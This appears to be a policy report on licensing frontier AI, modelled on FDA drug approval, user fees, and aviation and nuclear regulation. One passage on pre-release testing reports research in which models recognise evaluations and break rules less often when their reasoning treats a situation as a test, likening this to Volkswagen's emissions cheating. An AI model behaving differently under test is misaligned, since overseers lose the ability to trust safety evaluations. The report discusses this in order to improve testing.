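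A company that wants to use a new ingredient, meaning one not sold in US supplements before 15 October 1994, must notify the FDA at least 75 days before selling it and explain why it expects the ingredient to be safe. Ingredients already present in food in the same chemical form are exempt. The FDA can act more easily against products with new ingredients, because it needs to show only that there is too little evidence of safety, not that the product is harmful.

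### Ephedra, 1993 to 2004

Ephedra, also called ma huang, is a plant that contains ephedrine, a stimulant that raises heart rate and blood pressure. Companies sold it for weight loss and energy, often mixed with caffeine. The notice rule did not apply to ephedra because companies had sold it before October 1994.

The Texas health department began receiving reports of injuries from products containing ephedrine in December 1993. By September 1995 it had about 500, including eight deaths, according to a 1996 account by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. By June 1997 the FDA had more than 800 reports, and that month it proposed to limit the dose of ephedrine in supplements, ban combining it with caffeine and require warnings.

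The burden of proof then slowed the agency. In 1999 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the FDA for basing its dose limit on only 13 reports, and the FDA withdrew the limit in 2000. Injury reports are weak evidence because they don't show how many people took a product safely or whether the product caused the illness. Under the 1994 law, that uncertainty favoured the sellers. Christine Haller and Neal Benowitz reviewed 140 of the FDA's reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2000. They judged that ephedra had definitely or probably caused 31 percent of the cases and had possibly caused another 31 percent.

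Companies also held evidence that the FDA did not have. Metabolife, a leading seller, told the agency in the late 1990s that it knew of no serious injuries among its customers. The law did not require it to report any. In 2002, under pressure from investigators, the company handed over its records of customer calls. The General Accounting Office found more than 14,000 complaints in them, including 18 reports of heart attacks, 26 of strokes and five of deaths.

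In February 2003 Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old baseball pitcher who had taken ephedra, died of heatstroke. The same month the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published a government-commissioned review of ephedra. RAND concluded that people taking it lost about two pounds a month more than people taking a placebo and had two to three times the odds of symptoms such as palpitations. The FDA weighed that small benefit against the risk of heart attack and stroke and published a ban in February 2004. The ban took effect on 12 April, more than ten years after the first Texas reports. A federal judge in Utah ruled in 2005 that the FDA had not proved that low doses were dangerous, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in August 2006.

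A chemical relative of ephedrine, phenylpropanolamine, gives some idea of how much the law mattered. Phenylpropanolamine was an ingredient in non-prescription diet pills and cold medicines. The law required it to be generally recognised as safe, so doubts about its safety threatened its legal status. Manufacturers paid for a large study at Yale University, which linked the diet pills to strokes in women. The FDA asked companies to stop selling the drug in November 2000, and most did so quickly. Even under drug law, the whole process was slow. Doctors had published reports of strokes since around 1980, and the study took about five years.

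The ephedra case shows that a regulator with the burden of proof can take years to act on a real danger, but not that only premarket approval would have worked. A duty to test the product and report injuries would have given the FDA much of the missing evidence, and shifting the burden of proof once reports accumulated would have let it act sooner.

### Do companies send the notices?

In 2016 the FDA estimated that about 55,600 supplements were on the market and that companies introduced about 5,560 more each year. It had received fewer than 1,000 notices of new ingredients since 1994. These figures don't show how often companies failed to file required notices, because many new products contain only old ingredients and one notice can cover an ingredient used in many products.

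Individual cases are better evidence. In April 2012 the FDA warned ten companies that they were selling products with the stimulant DMAA although nobody had filed a notice for it. In 2013 FDA chemists reported another stimulant, BMPEA, in nine of 21 supplements whose labels listed the shrub *Acacia rigidula*. Pieter Cohen and colleagues later found it in 11 of 21 such products, but the FDA did not send warning letters about BMPEA until April 2015. Companies have reasons not to file notices, since a notice draws the agency's attention and becomes public, which lets competitors copy the safety case.

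A reporting duty with clear triggers brought in more injury reports. Since December 2007, supplement companies have had to tell the FDA about serious injuries. The Government Accountability Office found that the FDA received 948 injury reports of all kinds in the first ten months of 2008, up from 298 in the same months of 2007. Yet the FDA estimated that supplements caused more than 50,000 injuries a year, most of them probably minor.

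Frontier developers are few and well known, so a regulator would notice a missing filing for a public release more easily than the FDA notices a new supplement. A model that a company uses only internally would be as easy to hide as the stimulant BMPEA was in supplements.

### Who can act on the information

Disclosure protects people who can act on what they learn. An investor who dislikes a prospectus can decline to invest, and one who is unsure can invest a little and diversify. Even investors who never read the prospectus get some protection, because professionals read it and their trades affect the price. Supplement customers can also refuse to buy, but ephedra users could not weigh complaints that sellers withheld.

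People harmed by the misuse of an AI model are often not its customers. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital may never have bought anything from the developer, and its patients would have had no prospectus to read. Some customers may even want the dangerous ability, so a published test result that worries patients could attract criminals.

The developer's investors are better placed to act, but they care about a harm mainly to the extent that it costs the company money, through lawsuits, lost sales or new regulation. If a model helps someone cause $20 billion of damage and the courts hold the developer responsible for $1 billion, investors have a financial reason to worry only about the $1 billion. Stronger liability would therefore make disclosure work better, though no company could pay for a large enough disaster.

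People can sometimes use disclosures about harm they did not choose. A factory's neighbours were not usually its customers, but reported releases of toxic chemicals fell after the Toxics Release Inventory began. Those neighbours knew which factory to complain about, whereas a model's potential victims are scattered and most cannot tell in advance that they are at risk. Specialists can act for some of them. For example, companies that make DNA to order could screen orders more strictly if they learned that a new model helps users design dangerous viruses.

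Hilke argued that minimum standards work best when companies cannot effectively disclose the important facts and when buyers want much the same thing. Investors differ in how much risk they want, which is one reason merit review served them poorly. Hardly anyone wants a higher chance of dying in an epidemic, and few people can reduce that chance by reading a safety report. On those two conditions, the case for requiring approval is stronger for catastrophic misuse of AI than it was for shares. Hilke also thought regulators needed to know something the market did not. A government agency could meet that condition for AI if it had classified knowledge of weapons or attackers that the developer lacked, and if its staff understood the models well enough to use that knowledge.

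## Drug approval: the model behind calls for an FDA for AI

The FDA meets Hilke's condition of knowing something the market does not, because drug law requires companies to run experiments and submit the results before they can sell a drug. People who call for an "FDA for AI", as the psychologist Gary Marcus did before Congress in 2023, usually want the same requirement for AI developers. Congress took 56 years to build this system and acted mainly after scandals and disasters.

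### From labels to permission, 1906 to 1962

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 followed journalists' exposés of dangerous patent medicines. It required honest labels but let companies sell drugs without government approval, so the government had to find a bad drug on the market and prosecute. The Supreme Court ruled in 1911 that the ban on false labels covered false statements about a drug's ingredients but not false claims that it cured disease. Congress banned fraudulent claims the next year, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant to deceive.

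In 1937 a chemist at the S.E. Massengill company dissolved sulfanilamide, a drug for throat infections, in diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. According to *Certified Safe*, the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance and shipped 633 crates. Nobody tested it for toxicity until a month later, when doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths and an American Medical Association laboratory examined it. More than 100 people died. No law required a safety test, and the FDA could seize the remaining stock only because the label said "elixir", which implied that the product contained alcohol.

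The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a company to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe and then wait 60 days. Under this notice-and-wait rule, the company could start selling the drug if the FDA raised no objection.

In September 1960 the company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, judged the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which prevented the application from taking effect automatically after 60 days. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected roughly 10,000 children. The United States largely escaped because one reviewer kept finding grounds to object. But the company had already given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on their patients, a practice the law barely restricted. *Certified Safe*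 puts the number of affected US births at 17.

After the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, a company could no longer sell a new drug without the FDA's explicit approval. It had to prove that the drug was effective as well as safe, and to notify the FDA before testing it on people. The FDA also applied the new standard to drugs that had entered the market between 1938 and 1962, when companies had to show only that a drug was safe. By 1984 it had reviewed 3,443 of these products and found 1,051 of them, nearly a third, ineffective.

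### How a company gets permission today

Drug law still uses a notice-and-wait rule at the start of human trials and puts the approval gate at the point of sale.

| Stage | Who takes the drug | Main question | If the FDA does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application to begin human trials | Nobody yet; the company submits tests on cells and animals | Is it safe enough to try on people? | Trials can begin after 30 days, if an ethics board agrees |
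| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 people, usually healthy | What dose can people tolerate? | The trial continues |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work? | The trial continues |
| Phase 3 | About 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it beat a placebo or an existing treatment? | The trial continues |
| Application to sell | Nobody new | Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | The company cannot sell |
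| After approval | Anyone with a prescription | Are there rare or slow harms? | The drug stays on sale |

To get a drug approved, a company needs "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled trials. Researchers typically assign patients at random to the new drug or a comparison treatment, so any large difference in results probably comes from the drug. The company and the FDA agree in advance on an end point, the outcome that will count as success, such as survival after five years. By convention, a trial succeeds if a useless drug would produce results at least as good less than 2.5 percent of the time. The FDA has traditionally asked for two successful trials, and a useless drug would pass both about once in 1,600 attempts.

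FDA staff then take six to ten months to examine the data and weigh benefits against harms. They can refuse approval and list what is missing, or approve the drug with conditions such as label warnings, limits on distribution or further studies.

The FDA has less control over a drug after approving it. AI Now Institute describes a sharp drop in both the agency's power to act and its record of success. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. Withdrawal can also be slow. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on condition that the company confirm its benefit. A trial reported in 2019 found no benefit, but the FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023.

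### What the gate misses and what it delays

The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Most failures are less severe. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Safety problems later emerged with 71 of them, mostly serious enough for a new warning, but companies withdrew only three.

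Trials miss rare harms partly because they enroll too few people. If none of n patients suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. A trial of 3,000 people with no cases therefore cannot rule out a rate of one in 1,000, which would mean 2,000 injuries among two million users.

Nobody can count the harmful drugs that the approval requirement keeps off the market. By the FDA's rough figures, only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases. Many of the others do not work, and companies would have abandoned some of them even if the law had not required approval.

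The economist Sam Peltzman made the classic case that requiring approval does patients more harm than good. In 1973 he reported that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the 1962 law to about 16 a year after it, and he concluded that patients lost more by going without new drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones. But the decline began before 1962 and also occurred in other countries, so the law probably caused only part of it.

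The heart drug practolol illustrates both errors. In the 1970s, the pharmacologist William Wardell, who popularised the term "drug lag", estimated that practolol could save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors then discovered that it damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker stopped general sales. But similar drugs without that defect did save lives, and Americans got several of them years after Europeans.

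Later evidence suggests that the FDA used to take too long to review applications. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) studied the faster reviews that followed a 1992 law letting the agency charge companies fees. They estimated that earlier access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, against at most 56,000 years lost to drugs that companies later withdrew. The fees paid for more reviewers, and the law did not lower the standard of evidence, so the result does not show that fewer trials would be better.

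The right standard also depends on the disease. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated that for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the FDA should accept a more than 20 percent chance of approving a useless drug, instead of 2.5 percent. For prostate cancer, they found that even 2.5 percent was too lenient. An AI regulator would likewise need to set its standard by the harm at stake, asking for more evidence about a model that might help someone make a virus than about one that might give bad tax advice.

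### How the gate makes companies learn

The AI Now Institute thinks the most useful lesson for AI is that the FDA makes companies produce knowledge. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Before the FDA, the drug industry was about as opaque as the AI industry is now.

Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug companies test more under approval regulation because the regulator usually wants more evidence than they would. Companies also have a reason not to mislead the FDA, because they earn most of their profit from their newest products and will soon bring it the next one. Since 2007 the FDA has had to publish the analysis behind its approvals, and that analysis sometimes contradicts the company's conclusions. Doctors can then refuse to prescribe a drug, and insurers can refuse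 to pay for it, if they find the evidence unconvincing.

A disclosure-only duty can reveal what a company already knows, such as the 14,000 complaints in Metabolife's files. A legislature could also order companies to run tests without giving anyone a veto. But Carpenter and Ezell argue that the veto is what lets a regulator insist on good tests, because the regulator needs the results to decide.

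The AI Now Institute would also have developers prove that their products work. Companies now favour red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The companies choose the methods themselves, and red-teaming measures only failures, so nobody can weigh a model's risks against its benefits. The institute thinks drug-style approval suits specific applications better than general-purpose models, whose uses are open-ended. It would require thorough documentation from developers of the underlying models.

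### Where drugs and AI models differ

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell identify several conditions that make drug approval workable and ask whether frontier AI meets them.

A drug's molecule stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, but developers and customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools. This makes it hard to say when a modified model becomes a new product that needs its own approval. It also makes evidence harder to combine, because 10,000 patients can take the same pill while 10,000 users may rely on differently altered models. Carpenter and Ezell think research into models that resist harmful modification might help. The FDA's rules for medical devices that contain AI partly address the problem by letting a company get specified future updates approved in advance, but that would not work for open-weight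 models.

Uncertainty about harm is a more serious obstacle. Drug regulators know that many medicines strain the liver, and they have long-established ways to measure the damage. AI regulators may be unable to estimate the probability of the harms they can list, and there may be others nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell point out that financial regulators' stress tests before the 2008 crisis didn't include a large enough fall in house prices. They suggest giving testers deeper access to models, studying models' internal workings and collecting incident reports to build up a body of known risks, as happened in pharmacology. They also warn against choosing the harshest rule just because someone can imagine AI ending the world.

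Someone could also use an AI model to attack victims in many countries, and a developer could move somewhere with weaker rules. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common minimum standards matter more for AI than for medicine. They note that competition between countries does not always weaken rules, since European drug regulators moved towards the stricter American standard.

Theft or internal use of a model can cause harm before its release, whereas a failed drug usually goes unused. Carpenter and Ezell therefore suggest considering an approval requirement for large training runs or the data centres that host them. Congress similarly extended drug law to an earlier stage in 1962, when it began to control human trials after companies had distributed thalidomide as an experimental drug. Regulators could detect large training runs by their use of computing power, but only while such runs remain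 so expensive that few firms can afford them.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for an effective approval requirement may not exist yet. The hardest problems, in their view, are that rigorous tests are difficult to enforce and that AI lacks the large samples and well-defined risks found in medicine. Both problems might ease with experience. The FDA started in 1906 without a veto over drugs, and AI regulators could learn to run a stricter system by first administering registration or reporting rules. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that, under this gradual approach, a severe enough disaster might leave no chance to apply its lessons.

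### A design borrowed from aviation

To address harm before release, *Certified Safe* proposes requiring developers to get authorisation for any training run planned to use more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer would submit its design, its security measures and a forecast of what the model would be able to do at set points during training. As training proceeded, the regulator would compare the results with the forecast and could pause training if the model's capabilities far exceeded it.

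Before release, the regulator would have full access to the model and repeat a sample of the developer's experiments, preferably without revealing which ones. After release, the developer would report incidents and repeat the tests as new techniques appeared.

Aircraft rules are exact enough to make an approval process work. One, for example, requires emergency lights to stay on for at least ten minutes after a landing. *Certified Safe* concedes that AI has no comparable rules. It rates writing them, proving that a model meets them, and the risk of slowing American developers as "deep" challenges, meaning that approval cannot succeed without much more work. Its most urgent advice is to improve the tests first.

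Even with exact rules, a regulator depends on what companies tell it. *Certified Safe* describes how Boeing persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration to relax a requirement for the 737 MAX and concealed problems during certification. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

### What could replace a clinical trial

The closest AI counterpart to a drug trial ran from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes how researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks imitated the steps for making a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core steps, compared with 6.6 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual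 tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial could not rule out a slight hindrance or a large benefit.

A regulator would struggle to base approvals on trials like this one. A larger trial could narrow the range but would take longer, and developers had already released more capable models by the time this trial appeared. The trial also tested novices, but people with some training may gain more from AI.

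The laboratory tasks were a substitute for the harm that matters, since researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a real weapon. The FDA accepts similar substitutes, called surrogate end points. It may approve a cancer drug because tumours shrink, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. Medical researchers can later check whether shrinkage predicted survival, but AI researchers would need a record of disasters to make the equivalent check.

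Most AI evaluations use questions or simulated tasks, which a computer can run quickly and in huge numbers. By the 3/n rule, three million conversations without a given failure would show with 95 percent confidence that it occurs in fewer than one in a million conversations. The calculation holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones and the model behaves the same way in both.

The second assumption is now in doubt. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. Recognising a test does not prove that a model will behave differently in it, but researchers from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research (2025) found a direct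 link. They used special training to cut hidden rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent of test cases to 0.4 percent. They also found that models broke rules less often when their reasoning treated the situation as a test, so the training may have worked less well than the figures suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly for this reason.

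Car regulators have faced a similar problem. *Certified Safe* describes how Volkswagen fitted 11 million diesel cars with software that cut emissions only during laboratory tests. Its engineers did this on purpose, whereas a model could learn in training to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Researchers exposed the gap by measuring emissions on the road, and an AI regulator could compare test results with behaviour in real use. It might first permit release to a small group of vetted customers, monitor what happened, and then decide on wider release, much as drug trials move from dozens of people to thousands. However, attackers might wait for the wider release, and developers cannot recall a model once they have released its weights.

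Until the tests improve, a failed test will be more informative than a passed one. If testers get a model to produce working instructions for a weapon, they have proved that it can, but if they don't, they may have asked the wrong way or the model may have held back. A regulator could therefore justify refusing a model with a proven dangerous ability, or requiring strong safeguards, but its approval would be weak evidence that a model was safe.

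### Caution and politics

Critics of an FDA for AI worry about who would control it. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) predicts capture, politicisation and legal uncertainty. He says the FDA has ordered extra reviews of drugs for political reasons, and he expects an AI agency to punish companies that the government dislikes. The temptation would be stronger with AI because models produce speech. The AI Now Institute, which is far friendlier to the FDA, says that the agency's hurdles hinder competition, that officials move between the agency and industry, and that the fees companies pay give them influence.

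The history of the emergency contraceptive Plan B One-Step supports Londoño's concern about politics. In 2011 the FDA was ready to let people of any age buy it without a prescription, but Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, overruled the agency.

Londoño still thinks a formal approval process is better than the White House's informal interventions against AI models in 2026. He argues that under a licensing law, officials would have to give technical reasons in public and companies could appeal. In the Plan B case, a federal judge ruled in 2013 that Sebelius had acted for political reasons and ordered the FDA to lift the age limit.

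## Paying for a licensing agency: user fees and review deadlines

When companies need approval before they can sell a product, a shortage of reviewers delays sales. American drug companies faced this problem until 1992, when they agreed to pay for more FDA reviewers in return for faster decisions. An AI licensing agency would also need money and deadlines, and the drug programme provides more than thirty years of evidence on how each affects an agency's decisions.

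### The bargain of 1992

By the late 1980s the FDA had too few staff to keep up with drug applications. AIDS patients were protesting the wait for new medicines, but Congress did not want to pay for many more reviewers. Drug companies had opposed earlier fee proposals because the Treasury would have kept the money.

A user fee is a payment by regulated firms that funds the agency reviewing them. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), the fees had to add to the money from Congress instead of replacing it, and the FDA promised to meet performance goals in return (Holland & Knight, *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization*, 2026). A full application cost $100,000 in the first year. Companies accepted the fee because each month of waiting could cost them far more in lost sales.

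### What drug companies pay now

In the fiscal year that began in October 2026, a company pays $4,600,753 to submit a drug application that needs clinical data, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. The fee is half that if the application doesn't need clinical data. After approval, the company pays $416,857 a year for each product on sale, up to five products per application.

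User fees paid for 77 percent of drug review in fiscal 2025, or $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Congress sets the FDA's annual fee target by a formula that adjusts for inflation and workload. Annual fees on approved products make up 80 percent of the target and application fees the other 20 percent.

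This split protects the agency when few companies apply. In fiscal 2024, application fees brought in $214 million, a quarter less than the FDA expected, but annual fees came in 6 percent above the forecast and almost closed the gap. The FDA also keeps a reserve that covers 10 to 14 weeks of spending. To stop Congress from shifting the whole cost to industry, the law lets the FDA use the fees only if it also spends a minimum amount of general tax revenue. In 2025 the minimum was $288 million, and the FDA spent $399 million.

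A small business pays nothing for its first application, and drugs for rare diseases are usually exempt. In fiscal 2025 companies paid the fee on the equivalent of 68 full applications and did not pay it on about 51. Of the exemptions, 39 were for rare-disease drugs and 10 were for small businesses.

### The review clock

A review clock is the time within which an agency has committed, or is required, to decide an application. The FDA aims to decide standard applications within ten months and priority applications, which are for drugs that could be a major improvement for a serious disease, within six. For most novel drugs the clock starts only after a 60-day check that the application is complete, so the full wait is about twelve months for a standard application and eight for a priority one. The FDA aims to meet these deadlines for 90 percent of applications. Among novel drugs submitted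 in fiscal 2024, it had decided 38 of 40 priority applications and 27 of 29 standard ones on time, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*.

The FDA can meet its review deadline by refusing an application, and the company can then fix the problems and resubmit without paying again. If the company sends major new information during a review, the FDA can extend the deadline by three months.

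FDA drug reviews did get faster. In 2002, the General Accounting Office found that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) compares an average of more than 29 months in 1992 with current medians of 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones. That comparison, from a business lobby that wants Congress to renew the fees, somewhat exaggerates the change because a few very slow reviews raise an average more than a median.

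Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in a 2003 *Health Affairs* paper that review times fell as the FDA gained staff, and that it made little difference whether fees or taxes paid for the staff. Congress could probably have bought the same speed with public money, but it had not chosen to do so before 1992.

### Approvals just before the deadline

In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that after 1992, the FDA made many more of its approvals in the last weeks before a deadline. Drugs approved in the final two months had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times, and 4.4 times the odds of a new "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. The estimates were imprecise because the numbers of drugs were small, and the plausible range for withdrawals was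 1.3 to 27.8.

FDA staff replied that the team had some dates and classifications wrong, and that the agency's records showed no statistically significant difference. Carpenter's team corrected its data but stood by the main finding. In 2012 he and other colleagues published a larger analysis in the *American Journal of Political Science* that again linked approvals just before the deadline to more safety problems. Nicholas Downing's study of 222 new medicines, described earlier, found that those approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems.

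The deadline may not be the cause of these later problems. Reviewers can approve an obviously good drug early, so the drugs left for the final weeks may be the more doubtful ones, however carefully the reviewers work. Downing's team found that drugs approved in under 200 days had fewer later problems than the rest, which fits this explanation. But Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li reported in 2021 that drug approvals in several countries surge in December and before major holidays, and that drugs approved in these surges cause more serious side effects. Holidays don't affect how hard a drug is to judge, so this result suggests that haste does some harm.

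Approvals still bunch up just before the deadline. In the FDA's list of approvals for fiscal 2025, 25 novel drugs and biological products passed a priority review at the first attempt, on time and without an extension. The FDA approved 22 of them in about the last two weeks of the eight-month review, including 11 within a day or two of the deadline. The list shows that reviewers use all the time they have, but it doesn't show that they rush, because it covers only approvals and gives no safety results.

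Studies disagree about whether faster drug reviews lead to more harm from side effects. Mary Olson estimated in 2002 that cutting a review by one month was associated with 1 percent more reported hospital admissions from side effects and 2 percent more reported deaths. Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang found no such association in 2008 after allowing for other differences between drugs. Both studies relied on voluntary reports of side effects, which doctors file unevenly. The General Accounting Office found that companies withdrew 3.1 percent of new drugs for safety reasons in the eight years before the fees and 3.5 percent in the eight years after, a difference too small to mean much.

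An AI agency could better test the effect of deadlines by randomly assigning slightly different ones to similar applications, so that researchers could later compare the approvals. With a few dozen models, the comparison would detect only a large effect.

### Do the fees buy approvals?

A drug company pays the same application fee whether the FDA approves or refuses. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind* that the money buys reviewers and timely reviews but "does not buy yes". Companies also pay annual fees on approved products only, but these give the FDA little financial reason to approve more drugs. A formula fixes the total, so an extra approved drug lowers the fee for each product and adds almost nothing to the FDA's income.

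The companies' influence comes from the renewal of the fees, which expire every five years unless Congress extends them. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its goals with the industry. In the latest talks, officials and company representatives proposed changes to each other's wording until both agreed, according to the minutes. Consumer groups had a smaller role. In April 2026, officials gave them an overview of the proposed agreement, and the groups raised concerns about transparency and researchers' access to data, according to an FDA (2026) summary. At another meeting, patient and consumer groups asked whether the FDA would publish the changes it was recommending to the law, and officials agreed only to consider it.

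The AI Now Institute adds that the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay the fees, which could give them leverage over the agency. For the first ten years of user fees, the law did not let the FDA spend fee money on monitoring drugs after approval. The fees were for faster reviews, so other work had to compete for public money.

Nobody has shown that the fees bias individual decisions. Every new drug has gone through the fee system since 1992, so researchers have no similar group of recent American drugs reviewed without fees. They can show only that standards changed while fees grew. Jonathan Darrow, Avorn and Aaron Kesselheim reported in 2020 that 81 percent of new drugs approved in 1995 to 1997 had support from at least two main trials, compared with 53 percent in 2015 to 2017. An increase in drugs for rare diseases and cancer, where large trials are difficult,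 may explain much of the drop. In a 2022 article, Aaron Mitchell and colleagues reviewed the laws that renewed the fees and concluded that many of the added provisions favoured industry. Congress regards each renewal as a law it must pass, so lobbyists and members attach other changes to it.

### The renewal due in 2027

The current fees expire on 30 September 2027. On 14 August 2026 the FDA published a proposed agreement for the following five years. The public comment period closed on 16 October, and the FDA must send its final recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. RAPS's *PDUFA VIII FDA outlines goals program enhancements in commitment letter* reports that the proposal leaves the review deadlines unchanged.

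It would, however, let the FDA extend a deadline once, by three months, to resolve problems found in a factory inspection. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) also describes several fee changes that need legislation. A company that ran at least one early-stage trial in the United States would pay half the application fee, and only American companies could claim the small-business waiver. Both changes would pursue industrial policy through a fee meant to pay for reviews, and an AI fee could attract similar additions, such as a discount for developers that train models in American data centres.

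If Congress let the fees lapse, the FDA would lose the source of more than three-quarters of its review budget. The agency had about 11.5 weeks of reserves at the end of fiscal 2025. This gives the industry a powerful argument for quick renewal, but a lapse would also hurt the companies, because their applications would wait longer.

Fees do not guarantee experienced staff. The American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup* warns that recent turnover could prevent the FDA from delivering what it has promised. BioSpace reports that the FDA, under new leadership, reversed earlier advice to rare-disease companies, then changed some of it again after senior officials left in spring 2026.

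### Nuclear licensing charges by the hour

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, depends on fees even more than the FDA does. In 1990, Congress told it to recover roughly its whole budget from the companies it regulates. A 2019 law keeps that rule but has taxpayers pay for some work, such as preparing rules for new types of reactor.

Operators pay an annual fee of about $5 million per reactor, and applicants pay for each hour that staff spend on their case, recently about $320. An hourly charge matches the fee to the work, but applicants cannot know the final bill in advance, and the agency earns more from a slow review than a fast one. When reactors close, the operators of the remaining ones must cover the Commission's fixed costs through their annual fees, so Congress capped those fees in 2019. In 2024 it also cut the hourly rate for developers of advanced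 reactors to less than half the normal rate.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on keeping old ones running within a year. The Commission was to enforce these deadlines by capping the total it could charge in hourly fees. An applicant whose review ran late would pay less but would still need a licence. Former heads of the Commission warned that the order threatened its independence. The fee cap also gives reviewers a financial reason to stop asking questions, and studies of drug review deadlines suggest that this could be harmful even if late reviews never lead to automatic licences for unsafe reactors.

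### Drug deadlines and model releases

Frontier AI models become outdated much faster than drugs or reactors. Epoch AI found that the lead on its capability index, which combines many tests of AI ability, changed 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026. The median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change about five times during an eight-month priority drug review and seven times during a standard twelve-month review.

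If all developers waited equally long, their models would reach the public in much the same order, only later, so a model would not necessarily be obsolete when it got its licence. The harm to a licensed developer would come from competitors that did not have to wait, such as foreign companies and publishers of open-weight models. Users, including software companies that use models to find and fix security flaws, would also have older models for longer.

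Developers would submit updates as well as new models. In fiscal 2025 the FDA received 157 original drug applications but 3,454 requests to approve or review changes in how companies make existing drugs, or 22 for each original application. An AI agency would have to decide which updates need a full review. If it demanded one for every small change, updates could take up most of its staff's time. If it exempted all updates, a developer could release a modest model and then improve it past the danger threshold.

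A review can also overlap with development. For some urgent drugs, companies can send the FDA finished parts of an application before the rest is ready. An AI agency could test early versions during training, as *Certified Safe* proposes, and keep the final check short. A 30-day deadline would leave time for such a check, but not for experiments lasting several months on how novices use the model.

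### A budget for an AI agency

An AI licensing agency with 400 staff would cost $140 million a year if it spent $350,000 on each, including offices, computing and testing. That is close to what the FDA's drug review programme spent in 2025, about $341,000 for each of its 5,153 staff-years. AI specialists can earn far more in industry, so the agency might need a larger budget or fewer people.

If developers submit 14 models a year, each application costs $10 million. If five developers share the bill equally, each pays $28 million a year. Each model gets about 29 staff-years of work. The FDA's programme uses about 33 staff-years for each original application, but that includes overseeing trials and thousands of changes to existing drugs. The direct review of a novel drug takes 7,849 hours, or about four staff-years.

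The earlier example put the cost of delay at about $95 million a month for an average model, so three days of delay cost about as much as the $10 million fee. Doubling the agency's staff would add another $10 million per model and would pay for itself if it shortened the average review by a little more than three days. Drug companies made a similar calculation in 1992. Keeping a licensing agency's budget small therefore costs more than it saves, provided that extra staff shorten reviews.

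### What it means to depend on five payers

Drug fees come from thousands of products. A company with 50 of them would pay about $21 million in annual fees, less than 2 percent of the total, so the FDA could lose that company's money without cutting many reviews.

In the AI example, each developer supplies 20 percent of the budget. If one merges with a rival, moves its training abroad or stops making frontier models, the agency loses $28 million, enough to pay 80 staff. The other four would each have to pay $35 million to cover the loss. A reserve of 12 weeks' spending, which is typical for the FDA, would hold about $32 million and cover the loss for a little over a year.

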